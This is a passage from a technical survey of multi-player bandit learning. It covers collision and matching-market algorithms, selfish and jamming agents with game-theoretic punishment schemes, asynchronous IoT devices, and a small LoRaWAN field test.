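4. All agents play this matching for 2^p rounds, where 2^p is the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the number of pulls of the least explored pair in the matching.

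If the least explored pair has had 100 pulls, for example, the agents keep the matching for 64 rounds, which takes the pair past 128 pulls, the next power of two. Every epoch therefore takes at least one of the M·K pairs past a new power of two, and this can happen to each pair at most log₂ T times. With five agents, five arms and a million rounds, there are at most about 500 epochs.

The agents must also keep their messages short. After 2^p pulls, the sample mean has an error of around 2^(−p/2), so a follower rounds it to about 1 + p/2 binary digits. This number grows with ln T, so the follower sends only the change since its last message, without leading zeros, as agents do in SynCD. If it reported 38/64 after 1,024 pulls and now has 77/128 after 2,048, it sends a single 1 and a signal for the length, instead of seven digits. On average, an update takes a constant number of bits however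 long the game has lasted.

Shi and colleagues prove that BEACON's regret is at most of order M²K ln T / Δ, up to logarithmic factors in K. Here Δ is the difference in total value between the optimal matching and the next best. It is 0.7 in the table above, although agent 1's own values differ by only 0.1. The three algorithms compare as follows:

| Algorithm | What agents must know, besides K | Needs a unique optimal matching | Growth of the regret bound |
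|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Thrones | Enough about the means to choose ε and c | Yes | (ln T)^(1+δ) |
| METC | T | Yes, for this bound | M³K ln T / Δ |
| BEACON | Nothing | No | M²K ln T / Δ |

Δ affects how large T must be before the bound for Game of Thrones applies, although the bound itself seems not to depend on Δ.

In experiments with five agents and five arms, BEACON's regret after a million rounds was on average about a sixth of METC's over 100 random sets of means. BEACON's regret was also close to that of an algorithm with a central controller. Game of Thrones had more than 100 times BEACON's regret, so Shi and colleagues left it out of their plots.

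They describe BEACON as closing the gap between agents with and without a controller, since the lower bound for a controller is also of order M²K ln T / Δ. But that lower bound allows rewards to be correlated across agents and arms. If all rewards are independent, a controller can achieve order MK (ln M)² ln T / Δ, according to Boursier and Perchet. For 100 agents, this is about a fifth of BEACON's bound, ignoring constants, so the gap is still open for independent rewards.

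BEACON also works when the group's reward is not the sum of the agents' rewards. It could be the reward of the worst-off agent, or the sum of the logarithms of the agents' rewards, which favours equal shares. Regret is still logarithmic under mild conditions, but the leader needs a way to find the best matching under the new objective, and for some objectives this is computationally hard.

### When the arm keeps one of the agents

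When two employers make an offer to the same worker, the worker accepts one and only the other employer fails. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) models the employers as agents, who have to learn how well each worker does their tasks. The workers are the arms, and they already know which employers they prefer, so each arm has a fixed ranking of the agents. If several agents pull the same arm, the one it ranks highest receives the normal reward and the others receive nothing.

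The optimal matching is no longer a natural benchmark, because an agent may be able to leave it for a better arm. Economists use stable matchings instead. A matching is *stable* if there is no agent and arm that would both rather have each other than their current partners. In the table above, the arms' rankings determine which matching is stable:

- If both arms prefer agent 1, only the matching worth 1.0 is stable. In the other one, agent 1 would rather have arm 1, and arm 1 would rather have agent 1.
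- If arm 1 prefers agent 2, only the matching worth 1.7 is stable, because agent 2 and arm 1 are each other's first choice.

Group regret would not reveal individual agents' losses here. Suppose both arms prefer agent 1, but the agents play the matching worth 1.7 in every round. The group gains 0.7 per round compared with the stable matching, so its regret is negative. But agent 1 loses 0.1 per round compared with an arm it could have claimed. Papers on matching markets therefore measure each agent's regret separately, against its partner in a stable matching.

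A market can have several stable matchings, so this definition needs one more choice. Liu and colleagues give an example with three agents and three arms:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
| Agent 2 | Arm 2 | Arm 1 | Arm 3 |
| Agent 3 | Arm 3 | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| Arm 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 1 |
| Arm 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
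| Arm 3 | Agent 3 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |

Agent 3 and arm 3 always end up together, since they are each other's first choice. The other two agents can both have their favourite arm, or they can swap so that both arms have their favourite agent. Both matchings are stable. This gives two measures of regret for agent m:

- **Agent-optimal regret** is T times the agent's mean for its best stable partner, minus its expected total reward.
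- **Agent-pessimal regret** is the same with its worst stable partner.

Agent 1's best stable partner is arm 1, and its worst is arm 2. An algorithm can have low pessimal regret and still leave agents with much less reward than they would get from their best stable partners.

### How centralised UCB gets stuck

The Gale–Shapley algorithm finds a stable matching when all preferences are known. Each agent proposes to its favourite arm, and each arm provisionally keeps the agent it prefers most among those that have proposed to it. Rejected agents then propose to their next choice, until there are no more rejections. Each agent ends up with the best partner it could have in any stable matching.

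Liu and colleagues combine this with learning by using a central platform. In every round, each agent ranks the arms by upper confidence bound, and the platform runs Gale–Shapley on these rankings to assign the arms. Each agent's pessimal regret is at most of order MK ln T / Δ², where Δ is now the smallest difference between any two arms' means for the same agent. But optimal regret can grow in proportion to T.

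In the example, suppose all three agents have their favourite arms. Agent 3 pulls only arm 3, so its bonus for arm 1 keeps growing until it ranks arm 1 first. A lone agent would then pull arm 1 and correct its estimate. With Gale–Shapley, the following happens instead:

1. Agents 1 and 3 both propose to arm 1, which keeps agent 3.
2. Agent 1 proposes to arm 2, which prefers it to agent 2.
3. Agent 2 proposes to arm 1, which prefers it to agent 3.
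4. Agent 3 proposes to arm 3 and gets it.

Agent 3 has the same arm as before and has learned nothing about arm 1, so it submits the same ranking in the next round. Agents 1 and 2 are left with their second choices. Their optimal regret grows in every round, while their pessimal regret doesn't, because the new matching is also stable.

Liu and colleagues say that agent 3 never corrects its mistake, which is true if the other two agents rank the arms correctly. But those agents are also exploring, so they can misrank arms. If agent 1 happens to rank arm 3 above arm 2, it proposes to arm 3 in step 2, and agent 3 gets to pull arm 1. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, this evidently happened too rarely to help, since the optimal regret of agents 1 and 2 grew linearly.

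### Explore-then-commit

The platform can avoid this problem by separating exploration from matching. In explore-then-commit, it rotates the agents over the arms until each agent has pulled each arm h times. The agents then submit their rankings, the platform runs Gale–Shapley once, and each agent keeps its matched arm for the rest of the game. With a suitable h, each agent's optimal regret is at most of order K ln T / Δ².

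To choose h, the platform has to know both T and Δ. The theorem sets it to

h = (4/Δ²) · ln(1 + TΔ²M/4).

For two agents and a million rounds, this is about 3,400 pulls of each arm if Δ is 0.1 and about 157,000 if Δ is 0.01. In the second case, exploring two arms takes up almost a third of the rounds.

The bound has Δ² in the denominator, whereas a lone agent's regret grows only with 1/Δ. Liu and colleagues show that this can't be avoided in general, because one agent's learning can be expensive for another. Suppose both arms prefer agent 1, and the values are as follows:

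| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the stable matching, each agent has its favourite arm. If agent 1 tries arm 2, it loses only 0.1, but agent 2 loses at least 0.8. Agent 1 needs about ln T / Δ² tries to be sure which arm it prefers, and agent 2 loses most of its reward each time.

### The lower bound for globally ranked agents

Sankararaman, Basu and Sankararaman (2020), in *Dominate or Delete*, derive a lower bound from this observation. They study markets in which all arms rank the agents in the same order, a setting known as *serial dictatorship*. The only stable matching gives agent 1 its favourite arm, agent 2 its favourite among the rest, and so on.

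The lower bound applies to markets in which this matching gives every agent its favourite arm overall. For arms that pay 1 or 0, write a_i for the arm that agent i gets in the stable matching, and δ_j for the difference between agent j's best and second-best arms. For large T, agent j's regret is at least about

(sum over higher-ranked agents i of δ_j / kl(μ_(a_j)^i, μ_(a_i)^i)) × ln T.

Each higher-ranked agent must pull agent j's arm often enough to rule it out, and agent j loses at least δ_j every time. Agent j's regret is also at least what its own learning requires. In the last table, agent 1 must pull arm 2 about 22.5 ln T times, which adds 2.3 ln T to its own regret but 18 ln T to agent 2's. Agent 2's own learning would require only 0.46 ln T of regret.

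In the worst case, the lower bound for agent j is of order (j − 1) ln T / Δ² or K ln T / Δ, whichever is larger. This bound doesn't hold in all markets, because an agent can also gain when a higher-ranked one explores. In the first table of this section, if agent 1 tries arm 2, agent 2 could earn 0.9 from arm 1 instead of its usual 0.1.

Sankararaman and colleagues also give an algorithm, UCB-D3, that needs no platform and no knowledge of T or Δ. The agents first find their ranks in M − 1 rounds. All of them pull arm 1, and the one that matches with it has rank 1. That agent stays on arm 1 while the others pull arm 2, and so on. The arms' preferences break the symmetry between agents, whereas agents in the collision setting need random choices to break it.

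The agents then play in phases of doubling length, running UCB within each phase. After each phase, every agent uses collisions to tell lower-ranked agents which arm it got most often. The lower-ranked agents avoid that arm in the next phase. An agent that has wrongly given up an arm can return to it later. Agent j's regret is at most of order (j − 1)K ln T / Δ² + K ln T / Δ.

Sankararaman and colleagues compare this with the standard collision setting, where regret per agent can be of order ln T / Δ. They attribute the difference to the collision rule. In the standard setting, all colliding agents lose their reward, so they all notice the collision and can use it to coordinate, but here the agent that wins the arm doesn't notice the collision.

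This can't be the whole explanation, because agent 2 loses reward in the example even if a central platform handles all communication. The benchmark also matters. If the two agents only wanted to maximise their total reward, they would compare 1.8 for the stable matching with 0.9 for the other, a difference large enough to detect easily. The stable benchmark instead requires them to detect agent 1's slight preference for arm 1, and agent 2 loses reward while they do so.

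### The best current bounds

*Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (Wang and Li, 2025) closed the gap that UCB-D3 left between the upper and lower bounds. In its algorithm, agent 1 runs a single-agent algorithm on all arms, and each later agent runs one on the arms that higher-ranked agents aren't currently using. Agents keep their arms for blocks of ln T rounds and signal changes through collisions. Each agent's regret is at most of order M ln T / Δ² + K ln T / Δ, which matches the lower bound for the lowest-ranked agent. With M = 5 agents, K = 100 arms and Δ = 0.1, this is 1,500 ln T before constants, compared with 10,000 ln T for the previous best bound, K ln T / Δ².

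That earlier bound comes from a 2023 algorithm by Kong and Li. It is still the best that Wang and Li list for markets where arms may rank the agents differently. It bounds agent-optimal regret and holds without a platform. It is not known whether agents in such markets can also reach the lower rate.

All these bounds depend on the smallest gap between any two arms, even if comparing those arms doesn't affect which matching is stable. If agent 1 and arm 1 are clearly each other's first choice, agent 1 doesn't need to know which arm is its second choice. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (Basu, 2025) uses this fact in a market where the arms also have to learn their preferences. In each round, a platform collects the comparisons that agents and arms are sure of and looks for a *super-stable* matching, which is one that is stable however the remaining comparisons turn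 out. If there is one, the agents play it, and otherwise they explore.

The regret bound then depends on the "admissible gap", Δ_A. Each set of correct comparisons that is sufficient for a super-stable matching has a smallest gap, and Δ_A is the largest of these smallest gaps. If the necessary comparisons all have gaps of at least 0.5 and an irrelevant one has a gap of 0.01, the bound falls by a factor of at least 2,500. The guarantee covers only pessimal regret, because the platform stops exploring once it finds any stable matching, even if the agents could do better in another.

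| Market | Measure | Order of each agent's regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| All arms rank agents alike (Wang and Li) | Only one stable matching | M ln T / Δ² + K ln T / Δ |
| Arms rank agents differently (Kong and Li) | Agent-optimal | K ln T / Δ² |
| Arms also have to learn (Basu) | Agent-pessimal | K ln T / Δ_A² |

Only the first bound has a matching lower bound. Basu proves a lower bound on the number of rounds without a stable matching, but it is expressed as an optimisation problem, and it is not known how close the algorithm comes to this bound.

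Other recent work changes what agents observe or do once they have a partner. *Islands of Stability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also stops at a super-stable matching, but its agents learn only from noisy comparisons between two options. One intended use is assigning queries to language models, where judging which of two answers is better is easier than scoring each one. In *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025), each matched pair plays a game, so an agent's reward also depends on how it and its partner play. The benchmark is a stable matching in which every pair also plays an equilibrium of its game.

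## Selfish agents and agents that are not always active

In a matching market, each agent pursues its own reward. Most collision algorithms instead assume that agents follow a common plan even when they could earn more by breaking it, and that every agent pulls an arm in every round. Neither assumption fits radio devices very well, because their owners may compete and small connected devices transmit only occasionally.

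### What an agent gains by breaking the plan

Many plans end with each agent keeping one good arm for the rest of the game. In the running example, the agent on the 0.9 arm then earns 0.1 more per round than the agent on the 0.8 arm, or 100,000 more over a million rounds.

Boursier and Perchet describe several ways a selfish agent can get a better arm. If agents settle on arms first come, first served, it can stop exploring early and take the arm that looks best before the others are ready. It may choose wrongly, but that risk is small compared with the possible gain. If agents exchange data through forced collisions, it can send false data to keep the best arm for itself. It can also corrupt messages between other agents, because no agent can tell who caused a collision.

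A plan is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* if no agent can gain more than ε in total by deviating while the others follow it. For the plans above, ε grows in proportion to T.

Rotation reduces the temptation to cheat. If agent 1 stays on the 0.9 arm while agent 2 keeps rotating over the good arms, they collide every second round, and agent 1 earns an average of 0.45 per round instead of 0.85. Agent 1 benefits from staying only if agent 2 stops playing that arm.

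Giving up is the right response to a *jammer*, an agent that collides on purpose to hurt the others, regardless of its own losses. Boursier and Perchet point out that a selfish agent could pose as a jammer and have the best arm mostly to itself. An algorithm that protects against one kind of attacker is therefore vulnerable to the other.

Work on jammers measures the damage they can do. *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions* (Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm whose regret grows in proportion to the number of hostile collisions, up to logarithmic factors, and proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth. *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers agents that value arms differently. An attacked arm gives zero reward, so an agent cannot tell an attack from an ordinary collision.

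### A plan that agents have little reason to leave

Alternate Exploration, the version of DPE without a leader, is robust to a selfish agent. Agents see an arm's draw even when they collide, so a selfish agent can destroy their reward but can't mislead them about the arm. The others keep rotating over the M best arms whatever it does. Once they know these arms, the other M − 1 agents leave exactly one of them free in each round. The selfish agent can do no better than to pull that arm, as the algorithm requires.

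Boursier and Perchet prove that an agent can gain at most order ln T by cheating. Part of this gain comes from skipping exploration, which saves 0.86 ln T in the running example, or about 12 after a million rounds. The rest comes from the start-up phase, in which agents count each other and acquire ranks. That part of the bound is of order (μ_(1)/μ_(K)) · K³ ln T, or 81 ln T in the running example, ignoring constant factors.

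To make another agent lose an amount L of reward, a cheating agent must also give up at least (μ_(M)/μ_(1)) · L of its own, minus the logarithmic term. With μ_(1) = 0.9 and μ_(M) = 0.8, the ratio is about 89%.

No plan offers this protection if agents see only their own rewards. Suppose a selfish agent stays on the 0.9 arm for the whole game. The other agent gets only zeros there, just as it would if it were alone and the arm were worthless. A plan with low regret in that case must send the other agent to the 0.8 arm, so the selfish agent has the best arm to itself in almost every round. This proof relies on agents not knowing M, the number of agents, because M differs between the two cases.

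### Punishing a cheat

Alternate Exploration makes each agent collect its own data. Boursier and Perchet's second algorithm, SIC-GT, lets agents pool their data through forced collisions, as in SIC-MMAB, and adds protection against lies. It requires full sensing and at least three agents:

- **Echoes.** The receiver sends every message back. A cheat can turn a 0 into a 1 by colliding, but it can't turn a 1 into a 0. If 1001 arrives as 1101, the echo contains the extra 1 too, and the sender notices.
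- **Two leaders.** Agents report their sample means to two leaders, who check that they have received the same numbers. For each arm, the leaders discard the highest and lowest reports, so an extreme lie has no effect.
- **Rotation.** Agents take turns on the good arms, so no agent gains by securing a particular one.

If an agent detects interference, all agents punish for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this a "grim trigger". The agents don't know who cheated, so they have to make every arm unattractive.

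Punishing a cheat by pulling arms at random does not always deter it. Suppose two agents face arms with means 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the plan gives each agent 0.55 per round on average. If one agent punishes the other this way, the cheat can stay on the 0.9 arm and earn an average of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 per round, more than it would earn by following the plan.

Punishers therefore pull better arms more often. Let μ̄ be the average of the M best means, and let γ = (1 − 1/K)^(M−1). Each punisher pulls arm k with a probability of at least

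1 − (γ · μ̄ / μ_k)^(1/(M−1)),

or 0 if this is negative. In the example, that puts the punisher on the 0.9 arm at least 59% of the time, and the cheat earns at most γ · μ̄ = 0.37 on any arm. (SIC-GT needs a third agent for its checks, but the formula also works for two.)

If nobody cheats, SIC-GT's regret is at most of order

sum over bad arms of ln T / (μ_(M) − μ_k) + MK² ln T + M²K · (ln(ln T / Δ²))²,

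where Δ is the gap between the M-th best arm and the next. As in SIC-MMAB, the exploration term has no factor M. A cheat's possible gain is again logarithmic.

Punishment also hurts the punishers, so carrying out the threat may not be in their interest. A Nash equilibrium does not rule this out, because it only requires that no agent gains by deviating first. Boursier and Perchet leave stronger kinds of equilibrium as an open problem. An outsider that collides by accident could also trigger the punishment, so the method suits a closed group with a common clock.

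### Lying about preferences

Selfishness does more damage when agents value arms differently. In the example where both agents value arm 1 at 0.9, but agent 1 values arm 2 at 0.8 and agent 2 values it at 0.1, the optimal matching gives arm 2 to agent 1 and arm 1 to agent 2, for a total of 1.7. If agent 1 behaves as if arm 2 were worthless to it, an algorithm that maximises the total gives it arm 1 instead. Agent 1 then gains 0.1 per round, while the group loses 0.7. Boursier and Perchet use this kind of lie to prove that no algorithm can both approach the optimal matching in every problem and keep the gain from cheating below order T.

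They replace the optimal matching with a benchmark from economics, *random serial dictatorship*, in which agents take turns picking arms in a random order. An agent gains nothing by lying, because it gets the arm it picks. In the example, the expected total is (1.0 + 1.7)/2 = 1.35.

Their algorithm for this benchmark, RSD-GT, has logarithmic regret and also relies on punishment. The punishers must know roughly how much the cheat values each arm, so the guarantee covers only agents with similar values. With two agents and three arms, each agent's value for an arm can differ from a common value by at most about 10%.

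### When colliding agents split the reward

Collisions deter agents less if they still earn something. In *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), n agents on the same arm each receive 1/n of its reward on average. One of the paper's examples is a video platform, where creators who choose the same topic divide its audience.

In the running example, two selfish agents would still use different arms, since sharing the 0.9 arm would give each only 0.45. With a third agent, two share the 0.9 arm and one takes the 0.8 arm. Neither of the agents earning 0.45 would gain by moving to the 0.3 arm, although the move would raise the total from 1.7 to 2.0.

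Xu and colleagues give a formula for the equilibrium. The number of agents on arm k is μ_k / z, rounded down, where z is the largest value for which these numbers add up to at least M. Here z is 0.45, which puts two agents on the first arm, one on the second and none on the third.

The *price of anarchy* is the ratio of the best total to the equilibrium total. In this example it is 2.0/1.7, or about 1.18. Under this sharing rule it is at most (M + min(K, M) − 1)/M, which is always below 2.

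Xu and colleagues adapt Alternate Exploration to this model. In their algorithm, SMAA, each agent cycles through a list that contains each arm once for every agent that should be on it. The three agents would each play the 0.9 arm twice and the 0.8 arm once per cycle, so they all earn the same on average. Each agent's regret, measured against its best available choice in each round, is logarithmic, and so is the most it could gain by deviating. The theorem excludes exact ties between shares, such as 0.9/3 = 0.3 in this example.

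SMAA had the lowest regret in simulations with ten arms and either 8 or 20 agents. Convergence can be slow when agents first have to learn how many of them there are and what their ranks are. With 8 agents and 25 arms, the group was out of equilibrium in 14% of 500,000 rounds.

The bound on the price of anarchy applies to agents that already know the means. Li and Duan (2025), in *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing*, study selfish agents that learn separately, starting from private guesses. When agents collide, one of them, chosen at random, gets the whole reward, so the average share is the same as in Xu and colleagues' model. Yet the price of anarchy can be infinite. Agents that coordinate need roughly M times fewer rounds to learn the arms.

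Li and Duan also prove that a planner can't solve the problem by controlling what information agents receive, because agents gain by misreporting their own observations. The planner can solve it by recommending arms and setting side payments that make honest reports worthwhile. The group then reaches the best possible total at no cost to the planner.

### Agents that are rarely active

In Europe, a device in the 868 MHz radio band may transmit at most 1% of the time. *Multi-Armed Bandit Learning in IoT Networks* (Bonnefoi, Besson and colleagues, 2018) models such devices as agents that are each active with probability p in each round, independently of the others. Only active agents pull arms, so only they can collide.

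Suppose both agents in the running example use the 0.9 arm. The arm gives a reward only if exactly one of them is active, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected totals per round are therefore:

- **Both on the 0.9 arm:** 0.9 × 2p(1 − p)
- **On the 0.9 and 0.8 arms:** 0.9p + 0.8p = 1.7p

Sharing the best arm is better when 1.8(1 − p) is greater than 1.7, which means p is below 1/18 (about 0.056). At p = 0.01, an agent earns 0.891 per pull on the shared arm, compared with an average of 0.85 on separate arms. It would earn 0.9 in the shared-observations setting.

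The collision setting thus becomes more like the sharing setting when agents are rarely active. When p is below 0.056, both agents should choose the best arm, so they have to learn which arm is the 0.9 arm and which is the 0.8 arm. Agents that are always active do not need to make this distinction.

Selfish agents may share an arm even when the group would earn more if they split up. An agent that shares the 0.9 arm earns 0.9(1 − p) per pull and could earn 0.8 by moving, so it stays if p is below 1/9. Sharing is best for the group only if p is below 1/18. When p is between these values, the group loses reward, though in this example the loss is small, about 5% at p = 0.1.

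The similarity to the sharing setting also depends on the number of agents. An arm's expected reward is highest with about 1/p agents on it. At p = 0.01, that is 100 agents, and even then one of them collects the reward in only about 37% of the rounds in which the arm has one. Adding more agents lowers this percentage.

### Learning which arms to leave empty

*Constant or logarithmic regret in asynchronous multiplayer bandits* (Richard, Boursier and Perchet, 2023) studies a central controller that assigns agents to arms before knowing who will be active. All agents have the same activation probability, and there are at least as many agents as arms. If the best allocation uses every arm, the controller gets data on all of them by playing it, so its regret can stay constant as the number of rounds T grows. If the best allocation leaves some arms empty, the controller has to deviate from it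 to test those arms, and regret grows with ln T.

With p = 0.1 and the means of the running example, the best allocation for nine agents puts five on the 0.9 arm, four on the 0.8 arm and none on the 0.3 arm. A tenth agent should take the 0.3 arm. The controller's regret therefore grows logarithmically over time when there are nine agents and stays bounded when there are ten.

The controller doesn't know in advance which case it faces. Richard and colleagues' algorithm, Cautious Greedy, follows its current estimates but keeps at least one agent on every arm until it is confident that some number of arms should be empty. It then leaves that many empty at a time, rotating among the arms that might be the worst, until it can rule out particular arms.

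Replacing the controller with forced collisions would be difficult because, at p = 0.01, two given agents are both active in only one round out of 10,000 on average, and neither knows when the other is active. SynCD's extension to periodic activity avoids this problem only by giving agents a fixed timetable.

### Finding the best allocation is hard

Devices also differ in how often they transmit. Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet (2026), in *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, give each agent i its own activation probability p_i. If S is the set of agents on arm k, the arm's expected reward is

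μ_k · (sum over i in S of p_i · product over the other agents j in S of (1 − p_j)).

Finding the best allocation of agents to arms is NP-hard even for a controller that knows all the means and activation probabilities, as Dakdouk conjectured in 2022. The proof uses a problem already known to be hard, in which 3m numbers must be split into m groups of three with equal sums. Each number is scaled down to be very small and becomes the probability that one agent is active, and all m arms have the same mean. The total reward then reaches a certain threshold only if the agents' probabilities add up to the same total on every arm, so finding the best allocation would also solve the splitting problem. The researchers got the idea of using this problem from Claude Opus, but the proof it generated was wrong, and they worked out the correct one by hand.

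A fast greedy method takes the agents one at a time and puts each on the arm where it adds most to the total, or on no arm if it would add nothing. If no agent's activation probability exceeds q, the resulting total is at least e^(−q) times the optimum. This bound is 99% of the optimum for q = 0.01 and falls to 1/e, or about 37%, for q = 1.

The order of the agents can matter a lot. Suppose nine agents have activation probability 0.1 and a tenth has 0.9, and the arms have means of 1 and 1/30. If the nine come first, the greedy method puts them all on the good arm. That arm is then so busy that the tenth agent takes the poor one, for a total of 0.42. If the tenth agent comes first, the total is 0.91. With more agents, examples of this kind approach the 1/e limit. Taking the agents in decreasing order of activation probability raises the guarantee to at least 1/√e, or about 61%.

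Selfish agents can do far worse than the greedy method. Suppose ten agents, each active half the time, choose between an arm with mean 1 and one with mean 4^(−10), which is about one in a million. Each agent prefers the good arm, even with nine others on it, because the other arm's mean is so low. The good arm then gives a reward in about 1% of rounds, compared with 50% if only one agent used it. Arroues-Paykin and colleagues prove that the ratio between these two rates grows without limit as agents are added, even in the best equilibrium.

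Selfish behavior causes only a limited loss in the group's total reward if the arms are similar and not too crowded. If the arms have equal means, each agent is active with probability at most 0.01, and there is about one active agent per arm on average, the total reward at equilibrium is at most about 2% below the optimum. With about five active agents per arm, the optimum could be up to 11 times the equilibrium reward under the same theorem.

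### Agents that arrive and leave

An agent may also be present for only part of the game. Suppose one agent in the running example holds the 0.9 arm for the first 60% of the rounds and then leaves. If the other agent uses selfish UCB, it sees almost nothing but zeros from that arm during those rounds, so it tries the arm less and less often. It may then stay on the 0.8 arm for a number of rounds proportional to T after the first agent leaves. *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to motivate ACE, an algorithm for agents that come and go at arbitrary times and share no clock.

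An agent running ACE keeps a list of arms that it believes others are occupying:

1. It explores the remaining arms at random. If it collides on an arm most of the time, it adds the arm to its list.
2. It settles on an arm once that arm is clearly better than the others not on its list and two pulls in a row produce no collision.
3. With a small probability ε, it checks a random arm from its list. If enough recent checks produce no collision, it removes the arm and considers whether to switch.

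Checking for a free arm at rate ε wastes on the order of εT pulls over T rounds, but lowering ε lengthens the delay in finding one, which is about ln T / ε rounds. Setting ε to √(ln T / T) balances the two, making each of order √(T ln T).

Let M be the total number of agents, m the largest number present at once, and Δ the smallest gap between neighbouring arms among the m + 1 best. Compared with the best arms for the agents present in each round, regret is at most

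576e · mKM ln T / Δ² + 96 · m^(3/2) · M · √(T ln T) + 7704 · m²KM ln T + (4e · mKM)².

The agents must know T and m, and m can be at most K/2, so the running example would need a fourth arm. With that arm and a million rounds, the bound's second term alone is about 2.0 million, while two agents who never earned anything would lose only 1.7 million. So the bound is informative only for much longer games.

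In simulations with ten agents and 20 to 100 arms, ACE did better than this suggests. When agents on the best arms left midway, the regret of SMAA, MCTopM, Game of Thrones and DYN-MMAB grew linearly with time, while ACE's levelled off. Fan and colleagues state that all existing algorithms have linear regret in this setting. But Boursier and Perchet's survey credits a 2014 algorithm by Avner and Mannor with regret of order N·T^(2/3), where N is the number of arrivals and departures.

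### A field test in Rennes

In *Decentralized Spectrum Learning for IoT Wireless Networks Collision Mitigation*, Moy and Besson (2019) describe their field test with a single device running UCB. The network used LoRaWAN, a long-range standard for small connected objects, with transmission time limited to 1% on each of the three channels. The device sent a message every two hours for 11 days and counted an acknowledgement as a reward of 1.

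| Channel | Messages sent | Acknowledged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 868.1 MHz | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| 868.3 MHz | 61 | 7 | 11.5% |
| 868.5 MHz | 39 | 2 | 5.1% |
| All | 129 | 9 | 7.0% |

The learning device's success rate was 7.0%, about 1.3 times the 5.5% or so expected from a device that used the three channels equally. Boursier and Perchet state that it did twice as well as random choice, but that factor is Moy and Besson's projection for a device that has settled on the best channel, with a success rate of 11.5%. Moy and Besson did not run a second device for comparison.

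The projection is also based on nine successes. If the two better channels were equally good, a split favouring the 868.3 MHz channel at least this much would occur by chance about one time in four.

The test shows that a cheap device can run UCB on a real network without changing the network's protocol. It doesn't show how several learners affect each other, because with one learning device, all other traffic is part of the environment and the problem is an ordinary single-agent bandit.

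Bonnefoi and colleagues simulated 2,000 devices on ten channels, each device active with probability 0.001. Some devices could learn, while the rest stayed on fixed channels, crowding some much more than others. When 10% of the devices learned, UCB raised their success rate from 83% to 88%. The benefit shrank as more devices learned, because the learners filled up the quiet channels. When all 2,000 learned, they did no better than devices choosing at random, which already spread evenly over the channels and succeeded about 82% of the time.
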